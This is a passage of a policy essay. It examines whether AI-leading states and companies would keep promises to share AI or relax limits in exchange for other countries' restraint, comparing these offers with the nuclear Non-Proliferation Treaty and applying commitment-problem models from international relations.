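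He mentions developing countries only briefly. Coordinated deployment, he writes, "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries". For example, countries could align their approval rules so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner. That would be valuable, but it is only a possibility, and no one in particular is obliged to deliver it. The larger offer is membership in the coalition, which would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Ideally, he says, the whole world would eventually join. The essay does not say who would judge whether an applicant met the standards, though presumably the existing members would.

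Amodei also suggests that a country even three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If so, a country outside the coalition could be badly outmatched while it waits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. That description fits China better than the many countries in between, which could be admitted to the coalition.

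By September, Amodei (2026) had moved his emphasis from winning to slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, mainly because AI had begun to help build its successors. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that was possible and verifiable.

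The limits in this plan would fall on the leading companies, including his own, which partly answers the ladder-pulling charge. But he also wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage in which democracies would slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. The three steps offer nothing specifically to countries that are neither leading democracies nor authoritarian rivals. Like everyone else, those countries would benefit from safer AI, but they would be no closer to having it themselves.

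In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step more sharply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The main text is about American legislation and sets out five principles, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise of worldwide benefits depends on the same assertion.

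### Benefit sharing as a separate offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treatment of what AI leaders could offer. The paper, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, sorts the options into the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money, for example from a global fund financed by AI profits.

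The choice of what to offer matters because governments want different things. Cheap access to an American model could improve a health service in Malawi and still leave the country dependent on an American company. Computing power and training would do more to make it independent, but also more to spread dangerous capabilities. Money avoids both problems, but a company or legislature would have to agree to provide it.

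Dennis and colleagues note that leading states could make benefits conditional on following safety rules, which would make sharing one half of a bargain, though they do not propose limits on anyone. They also list ways sharing could fail. It might be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, or impossible if the leaders' interests conflict. Leaders could also use it to pressure weaker states. Dennis and colleagues observe that a leading state may see that pressure as a benefit, while a recipient that wants self-determination would see it as a cost.

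They recommend starting low-risk help immediately, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals. They leave more ambitious sharing to international talks, possibly at the United Nations. This is a reasonable way to avoid promising something unworkable, but it postpones the forms of sharing that would most reduce a country's dependence.

### The offers side by side

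| Plan | Who is limited | What others would get | When | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Members, by their own rules; non-members, through the chip supply | A share in the benefits of safe AI | No date | Members | Paper |
| Dennis and colleagues, 2025 | Nobody directly | Computing power, access to AI, or money | Low-risk help now, the rest after talks | Those who provide it, perhaps after UN discussions | Paper |
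| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Everyone | Continued use of current AI; possibly infrastructure and security | Current AI throughout; an end to the halt when superintelligence is safe to build | The United States and China at first | Paper |
| Amodei, June 2026 | China and perhaps other outsiders; members, by shared safety rules | Chips and other benefits on joining | When a country meets the standards | Not stated | Company leader's essay |
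| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Everyone developing frontier AI | Published research, and frontier companies in more countries | From the start of the deal | Governments, weighted by bargaining power | Paper |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Frontier companies in democracies, then China if it agrees | Safer AI, with no separate offer | No date for global coordination | Companies and democratic governments | Company leader's essays, with one commitment by Anthropic |

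None of these offers is government policy, and four are research proposals. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote the September essay in a personal capacity, although he commits Anthropic by name in it to admitting outside evaluators. This promise concerns how Anthropic builds AI, and by November the company had begun working with evaluators.

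Dennis and colleagues point out that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and that Google DeepMind's mission is to make sure AI benefits everyone. Neither statement gives a particular country anything it could claim.

The plans that set a date for what restricted countries would get in return offer things the leader can easily spare or would want to provide anyway. The exception is Plan A, which would require American companies to publish their methods from the beginning. Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

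### Chip exports: tiers, deals and reversals

The United States government has come closer to a formal offer than any of these papers, in a rule that never took full effect. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically nothing. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle group.

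Each country in the middle group could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. A government could double that allowance by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. This answered all four questions. The middle countries were limited, they were promised more chips once they signed, and Washington would decide whether the terms were good enough.

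The terms were humiliating for some of them. Poland, for example, objected to being ranked below its NATO allies. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. A government that had started preparing for an agreement in January would have had no agreement to sign four months later.

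Separate deals replaced the tiers. That same week President Trump visited the Gulf and announced a huge AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, which according to press reports might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirates had been in the middle tier under the January rule and did much better by bargaining alone, but they had money and energy to offer that most countries in that tier could not match.

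In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that promoted exports of American AI. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) concluded that the plan treated the rest of the world mainly as a market and offered allies little reward. The plan also criticised the UN, the OECD and the G7 for advocating "burdensome regulation". Selling chips and models shares technology, and a paying customer may get them faster than a treaty partner would, but a sale does not oblige the seller to keep selling.

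American policy towards China changed even more often. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. In July it said it would allow them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. The government had justified the restrictions on security grounds, but it loosened them twice that year in return for a share of the revenue, without requiring China to accept any safety rule.

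Access to models has also been unreliable. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the American government restricted OpenAI's models as well.

### The call to slow down and the White House Accord

The September essay appeared on a Saturday, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had publicly agreed with it, according to Parekh. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Gibson reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down, and OpenAI had already delayed a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

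In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Foreign governments could ask more broadly why American companies and officials should set a pace that other countries would have to live with. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. A slower pace would most help the governments with the fewest experts, so they could benefit from an American slowdown even if the United States offered them nothing else.

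The US government responded with a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

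Companies made these promises to one government, which supports them but has not made them legally binding. The promises include dates and outside auditors, which Article VI lacks, and this shows that incumbents can accept both when they want to. Foreign governments are not parties to the accord, though, so a country such as Indonesia would have no standing to complain if a company dismissed its auditors.

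### China and the argument for a wider lead

China did not take up the call to slow down. Parekh summed up the first weekend's official reaction as "Washington and Beijing pass". The Fudan University researchers who had objected to Anthropic's June pause proposal do not speak for the Chinese government, but Beijing might agree with them, since Amodei's plan would have China slow down alongside American companies while export controls continued to deny it the best American chips.

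Some Americans think democracies should get further ahead first. Anthropic argued in a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028 that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Amodei wrote in June that building a coalition would put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, even if some countries never joined. Under his September rule, democracies can slow down only by the amount they are ahead, so a bigger lead would also give them more time for safety.

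There is also a bargaining argument for this. A Plan A co-author said in the LessWrong exchange that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. But by the same logic, the more the United States widens its lead, the less it will want one. A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard warns that Beijing might respond by acting before it is too late, for example against Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of the problem to a belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins everything, which leaves little to negotiate.

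In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes an approach that offers China something in return. He argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, then drop the threat in exchange for both countries slowing down. This is coercive, but it would at least let China end American restrictions by agreeing to slow down.

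The two governments have been discussing less ambitious measures. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to share AI research and find a way to define urgent safety concerns. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought that neither was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. When Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) recounts that after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

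An incident channel could prevent a disaster that would hurt every country, but other governments are not part of the dialogue. Official policy toward them currently consists of American export controls, American willingness to sell, and Chinese assistance such as Xi's training places. None of this commits the United States or China to relaxing a limit or sharing frontier AI by a particular date.

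### Who compares AI with the bomb

Americans in the industry often compare AI with nuclear weapons, usually to convey how powerful or dangerous it is. Musk said again in September that human-level AI is a greater risk to mankind than nuclear weapons. Amodei wrote that AI resets geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically "an arms control deal" between the United States and China. None of these comparisons is about the countries that gave up the bomb and what they were promised in return.

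The clearest comparison on behalf of the developing world is still the complaint in Pakistan's Express Tribune that Atoms for Peace only "leased" nuclear expertise, but this is one newspaper essay, from a country that built its own bomb outside the NPT. The Diplomat complains of AI "haves" and "have nots", terms diplomats have long applied to the NPT, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has similarly warned of new divides.

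All three complaints are about access, which makes Article IV the closer nuclear parallel. None is a demand that American or Chinese companies give up the AI they already have. That may change if an agreement ever requires other countries to stop building their own. For now, many of those countries can still look for a better offer from another AI provider. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) finds that developing countries have more choice of AI partners than before, as China, India and the Gulf states all expand what they provide.

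## Whether AI leaders would have reasons to keep such promises

AI leaders would have to deliver most of what they offer well after other countries had accepted limits. The people making the offers may be sincere, but whoever is in charge then will decide whether to honour them. Political scientists have studied such promises for decades, mainly to explain why wars start.

### Why sincere promises can fail

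In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two states cannot reach a bargain they would both prefer to war because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. In Fearon's examples, neither government deceives the other, each knows exactly what the other wants, and neither changes its mind.

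In "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight in the open. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on one. A state that is growing stronger also struggles to make a believable promise. It would like to promise its rival good terms later so that the rival does not attack now, but both know that it will demand more once it can.

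Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several versions of the problem to a single cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In his model, two states divide a benefit every year. Either can use force to secure a share for itself, but this destroys part of the benefit. Bargaining breaks down when

dM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

B is the value today of all future benefits. M₁ is what the rising state could secure by force, and M₂ is what its rival could. The discount factor, d, is how much a government values next year's benefits relative to this year's. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 90 now. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what remains to share once each state has as much as it could take by force.

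Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly benefit is 1 and d is 0.9, so B is 10. The rising state could take 2 by force today and 7 next year, while its rival could take 6 today. The left side is then 4.3 and the right side is 2, so bargaining fails. The rising state could give its rival all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. From next year the rival could expect at most 3, because the rising state would never settle for less than the 7 it could take by force. That 3 is worth 2.7 today, so the best believable offer is 3.7, less than the 6 the rival can get by attacking now.

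Countries without nuclear weapons or frontier AI would seldom go to war over them. They can instead stay out of the agreement and build the technology themselves, as India did with nuclear weapons. Powell's reasoning still applies, because joining an agreement can shift power. A country that stops work on its own AI loses engineers and facilities it would need to start again, while an incumbent under no such limit keeps improving. By the time the incumbent is supposed to keep its promise, the country has less to bargain with than when it signed.

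### A test for the due date

On the due date, a self-interested government or company will keep a promise only if

cost of keeping it ≤ leverage of the others + loss of reputation

The sacrifice involved in keeping a promise is what the promisor gives up minus anything it gains by keeping its word. Leverage is what the states that received the promise can withhold or impose after a breach. Loss of reputation is the damage to the promisor's other dealings when third parties trust it less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is impossible or brings losses. In these terms, a promisor commits itself by increasing in advance what it would lose through leverage and reputation if it broke its word.

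The test fits the nuclear record quite well. To disarm, France or Russia would have to give up what its leaders regard as the ultimate guarantee of survival. Non-nuclear states can respond to delay by refusing stricter inspections and by complaining, but the complaints have probably lost force with repetition because other states already expect the five nuclear powers to miss the next target. Article IV is much easier to honour. A reactor sale earns money and a radiotherapy course costs little, which helps explain why the nuclear powers have kept that promise better.

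Some leaders keep burdensome promises because they think they should, and nobody can measure reputation on the same scale as warheads. The test is most useful for identifying promises backed only by goodwill.

### When the parties will need each other again

Governments deal with each other every year, so one that cheats today may lose the benefits of co-operation for a long time. Let V be the yearly gain from co-operation and G the one-off gain from cheating. If the others respond to cheating by ending co-operation for good, the cheat loses V every year from next year on. In today's terms that loss is dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1−d). The promise is worth keeping if

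dV/(1−d) ≥ G

Suppose V is 10 and G is 60. If d is 0.9, future co-operation is worth 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90, so the government keeps its promise. If d is 0.8, it is worth only 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40, so the government breaks it. The break-even d is about 0.86. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a modest difference in patience can determine whether a government keeps its promise.

| Situation | d | Yearly gain at stake | Value of future co-operation | Gain from cheating | Promise |
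|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient promisor | 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 60 | Kept |
| Impatient promisor | 0.8 | 10 | 40 | 60 | Broken |
| Patient promisor, but others can withhold only a tenth of their co-operation | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 60 | Broken |
| Patient promisor that needs its partners half as much | 0.9 | 5 | 45 | 60 | Broken |

The position of the nuclear powers after 1995 resembles the third row. They gain a great deal each year from other countries forgoing nuclear weapons. In principle, they could have lost all of that gain as long as a majority of members could still refuse to make the treaty permanent and later let it lapse. Once the treaty was permanent, the nuclear powers would keep most of the gain whatever they did about Article VI, though aggrieved states could still withhold further cooperation, such as accepting the Additional Protocol. In the example, this change corresponds to a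 drop in the possible loss from 90 to 9.

This exaggerates the leverage that non-nuclear states gave up, because they needed the treaty too and might never have let it lapse. If the treaty's end would have meant a loss of 90 for the nuclear powers, they would have had to think it at least two-thirds likely before giving up a gain of 60. It is hard to believe that any of the five thought it that likely. A vote on renewal had a better chance of winning more modest steps, such as a halt to producing bomb material, because G is much smaller for these than for disarmament.

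### A lead that ends the need for partners

For an AI incumbent, V is what it gains from other countries' markets, minerals, engineers and diplomatic support. Finke expects reputation to be the main thing binding great powers to an AI agreement. He notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. If AI could do the research, manufacturing and defence work that a country now needs partners for, V would fall. With d at 0.9 and G at 60, the incumbent breaks its promise once V drops below about 6.7, and if V reaches zero, it does so however patient it is.

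Cheating can become the better choice even if the incumbent is unsure of such a breakthrough. A very patient incumbent, with a d of 0.95, would value future co-operation at 190. If there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that AI makes its partners unnecessary, the effective d falls to 0.855 and the value of co-operation to about 59, slightly less than the gain from cheating.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a narrower promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. They identify two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that how the United States behaves today is weak evidence of how it would behave under far fewer constraints, and penalties that look large now might look trivial to a much richer country. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new officials take over and existing ones may want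 more once dominance is within reach. They add that states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings. Fearon noted that repetition does not make a truce between gunslingers safe, because one who has been shot cannot retaliate.

Some plans for AI would deliberately create this situation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes, and opposes, a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and take unilateral control of its development worldwide. If the government promised during such a race to share the results afterwards, it would have to keep that promise when it needed other countries least. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the same kind of race and concludes that there is a significant risk that rivals would attack before anyone finished.

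Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage, which would require reducing the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level. They also point out that rivals who are unsure what AI can do may need only modest reassurance, and only until they catch up. A richer country doesn't necessarily trade less. For now, American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, so V is well above zero.

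### How AI promises compare with Article VI

| AI promise | Nuclear counterpart | Cost of keeping it | Leverage of other states | Credibility compared with Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To limit oneself later | Article VI | Probably rises with time | Slight, except for key suppliers and rivals | Lower |
| To relax limits on others when it is safe | None | Loss of a protected lead, unless the incumbent is under the same limit | Slight | Lower, unless the limit is shared |
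| To accept the same limit from the start | None in the NPT | Begins at once | Rivals can resume development | Higher, if others can check |
| To share AI or its income | Article IV | Low for older models, high for the best models and chips | Custom, and supplies in a few cases | Higher for older models and paid access |

A promise of later self-restraint is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, mainly because a lead in AI may compound. Having thousands of warheads does not help a country build the next thousand faster, and extra warheads soon add little. Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead in AI could grow into a much larger one. If so, the leader would have more to give up with each year it delayed keeping its promise.

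Governments own their nuclear arsenals and can dismantle them, but private companies hold AI technology, so an American promise about AI would depend on companies that Washington might have to compel. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to co-operate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, points to the financial pressure on the companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord, citing a leaked filing that showed Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025.

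Patell and Guest think the difference between company and state matters less than it seems, because governments can buy what companies build. They cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that the analysts treated private firms' abilities as an extension of state power. This gives foreigners a good reason to fear an American company's technology, but no reason to rely on its promises. A foreign government may hold Washington responsible for what the company does and still be unable to count on Washington to make the company keep its promises.

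Governments can change course quickly. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another among the reasons that parties cannot commit themselves. Much American AI policy has not even been in legislation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that a 2023 order requiring companies to share safety details with the government disappeared after a change of administration. When the Trump administration abandoned the three-tier chip rule in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found few signs of what officials wanted beyond rewriting it. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes President Biden's export rules as cumbersome but clear enough for allies and companies to plan around, and says the second Trump administration broke with that approach. Article VI is at least part of a ratified treaty, which each new American president inherits.

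### Who decides when it is safe

A promise to relax limits "when it is safe" is also weak because whoever makes it may get to decide when that is. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can resume without risking catastrophe. If AI is as dangerous as they believe, fixing a date in advance would be reckless, but their condition leaves as much to judgement as the nuclear powers' talk of creating the right environment for disarmament.

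People would also have strong reasons to influence the judgement. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition, whatever its purpose. He also warns that someone might spend resources to keep an agreement in place after safe development had become possible. An incumbent exempt from the limits would have an obvious motive to do so. Indonesian officials can read independent estimates of Russia's warhead numbers, but they would find it much harder to challenge a claim that the latest safety research was still inadequate, especially if most of the experts worked for the incumbent.

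The same claim would be more believable from an incumbent that was losing income under the limit too.

### Limits that bind the incumbent from the start

A shared limit also requires the incumbent to start complying on the first day, which avoids the worst feature of Article VI. If the incumbent stops complying, the others can stop too. But Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Since perfect verification is impossible, she suggests making cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the better choice.

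*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers which agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. Such an agreement lowers G in the formula. If the others would catch a cheat within weeks and resume their own development, G might fall from 60 to 20. Even the impatient promisor in the earlier example, for whom future co-operation is worth 40, would then keep its word. The paper also argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a party that left would lose more security.

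This kind of enforcement works best between close competitors. The United States would take a Chinese threat to resume development seriously, but would largely ignore the same threat from Peru. Smaller countries would benefit from a shared limit mostly because the leaders were monitoring each other.

### Why sharing may be easier to believe

Unlike a state that dismantles a warhead, an incumbent that gives Kenya a copy of a trained model still has the original. Making the copy costs almost nothing. Running the model for millions of people requires chips and electricity, but a company can charge for that. Keeping a promise to share an older model or provide a paid service may therefore cost the incumbent almost nothing, or even make it money.

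An incumbent may also gain little by withholding AI if others are going to catch up anyway. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised "distillation", or training one model on another's outputs. An incumbent whose lead is shrinking ought to lose less by sharing. Anthropic instead urged tighter export controls, so a shrinking lead can also make an incumbent more protective in the short run.

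A few countries have leverage through the supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential inputs for making them. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes how China withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets from the United States. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let China buy better chips, which The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed to fear of trade disruption. If that is right, leverage can change an AI leader's policy within months. But most countries with this much leverage are already rich or powerful. If Malawi stopped buying American AI services, no American company would suffer much.

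### Horowitz and Kahn's objection to the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, reject the nuclear comparison. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI is also much harder to keep from others, because it has no equivalent to the plutonium or enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, competitors will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Trained models are software, which companies want to sell widely.

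The third difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is in strategic value. A country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one changes how others treat it, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, like aircraft or electricity. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think export controls on AI can delay the technology's spread but cannot stop it. They would rather build on standards bodies like those for civil aviation and telecommunications.

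Much of this argument is about whether restrictions on AI would work, not whether incumbents would keep their promises. If too much of the technology spreads despite the restrictions, an AI bargain will fail whatever the incumbents do. Their promises to share the technology would also lose most of their value, since other countries would soon have it anyway.

So far the restrictions have only partly failed. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, while Mahmood puts it at around 4 per cent. Yet the best Chinese models are less than a year behind. Incumbents can still withhold computing power, so it matters whether they would keep a promise to provide it. A promise to share models matters less, because models spread faster.

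AI capability, unlike a bomb, can be shared in stages, which makes a promise to share it easier to monitor. An AI leader can share last year's model this year and a better one next year, so other countries would notice a breach early.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. A country with that advantage would no longer need partners, so other countries would have the most reason to doubt its promises. Horowitz and Kahn's objection to the nuclear model is also weakest in this case. If AI instead remains an ordinary, fast-spreading technology, the nuclear model fits badly, but the commitment problem is also fairly mild.

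### Whether only equals make lasting arms agreements

McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China under President Biden and on Russian arms control before that, raises a different historical objection in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He argues that states have agreed bilaterally to limit strategic weapons only when they were already roughly equal, or when one had concluded that it could not win. SALT II, START and New START set the same limits for both sides. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles but did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead.

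McGuire's main exception is the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. He attributes the treaty to Mikhail Gorbachev's belief that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race. He finds no case in which a leading country gave up its overall advantage by agreement, or in which a country that still hoped to catch up accepted limits on a critical technology.

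The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lends this some support, noting that only two of the nine nuclear-armed countries, the United States and Russia, have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. But that means McGuire's cases all come from one rivalry, so they cannot show whether equality was necessary or just typical of those two countries.

Equality between the parties has not made agreements last, either. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the two sides were no longer equal. New START expired in 2026 even though the American and Russian arsenals were still about the same size. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old kind of treaty can return in a world with three nuclear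 "peers".

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan roughly three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, held for only about 12 years, until Japan gave notice in 1934. The NPT is far more unequal but has lasted much longer. Neither treaty contradicts McGuire, since both have more than two parties and left the leading powers ahead. But the NPT suggests that unequal states can make a lasting agreement if the leader does not have to give up its lead, whereas a promise like Article VI requires the leader to give it up.

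McGuire wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead over China grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects Beijing would then accept a deal in return for even modest limits on American AI. China would have little leverage in the talks, he writes, but would be more likely to comply because it would fear detection and reprisal. His argument doesn't explain why the United States would keep its side of the deal once China could neither retaliate nor catch up. Chinese negotiators would surely notice this. Brazil and Indonesia, which have no prospect of equality with either country, would be in an even weaker position with only a promise of later restraint.

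## Treaty terms that would make later relaxation or sharing harder to avoid

Brazil and Indonesia cannot catch up with the United States in AI before they sign an agreement, but they can bargain over its wording. Article VI sets no amount or date for disarmament and provides no verifier, judge or penalty. Other treaties have all of these, so negotiators know how to write them. No wording can force a powerful government to keep a promise, but some terms give it stronger reasons not to break one, and others take effect even if that government does nothing.

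### A fixed term with a vote on renewal

If a treaty ends on a known date, an incumbent that wants it to continue has to ask the other parties to renew it. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that a temporary agreement can be more dependable than a permanent one. A government that cannot foresee who will gain from an agreement may refuse to bind itself permanently, or may sign and then break its word when circumstances change. It can more honestly promise to keep the same terms for five years. In her random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series, more than half had a fixed term, and fixed terms were more common where the future was hard to predict. She adds that a treaty may be permanent because it is too vague to require much, a description that fits Article VI.

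The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They agreed to a limited term, after which they would renegotiate. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Brazil, which had the largest quota, gave up part of its advantage by agreement, which the nuclear powers have never done for the non-nuclear states.

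But the African producers had become stronger by the time they renegotiated. A renewal date helps whichever side has grown stronger since the last one. India could use the date to demand better terms if its companies were closing the gap in AI, but Washington could do the same if the American lead had grown.

The NPT's fixed term began as a safeguard for American allies. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice. West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The superpowers chose 25 years, perhaps because the nuclear age was then about that old. Switzerland, however, connected the term to disarmament, saying that non-nuclear states could not tie their hands indefinitely if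 the nuclear powers failed to limit their arms.

By 1995 the European allies had American military help and security guarantees, and no longer wanted the insurance of a limited term. Article X listed permanent extension among the options, so one majority vote could end all later votes on extension. An AI agreement could leave out that option and use much shorter terms, since the NPT's 25 years would be far too long for a technology in which the leader is months ahead. Onderco cites Koremenos's finding that about half of security treaties have a fixed term, with an average of five years.

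### Limits that loosen unless members renew them

Restricted countries may need the treaty too much to vote against the whole of it. A narrower term would make one limit lapse and leave the rest in place. For example, a cap on training could rise tenfold on 1 January 2032 unless a majority of the restricted countries voted to keep it unchanged. An incumbent could then no longer keep them restricted by stalling.

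The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made the return of sanctions the default. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a rule can change the legal position automatically but still depends on governments to act on it.

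The main risk of automatic expiry is that it may lift a limit while the danger remains. For example, a cap might exist because nobody knows how to control a more powerful system. If researchers still do not know how in 2032, but the vote to renew the cap fails because of a dispute over Taiwan, companies may legally build the system. The NPT's members risked something similar when they considered renewable terms in 1995, but the end of the NPT would not have immediately produced a bomb, whereas companies with idle data centres could start a larger training run almost at once.

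A treaty could reduce this drawback by letting the incumbents' privileges lapse instead of the safety limit. If an agreement allowed American and Chinese companies to train larger models than anyone else, their exemption could expire on the set date unless the restricted countries voted to renew it. A deadlock would then leave everyone under the stricter limit. The incumbents would have a strong reason to keep their promises before the vote, but also to reject the clause when the treaty was drafted or to leave the treaty shortly before the date.

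### Finke's relaxation conditions

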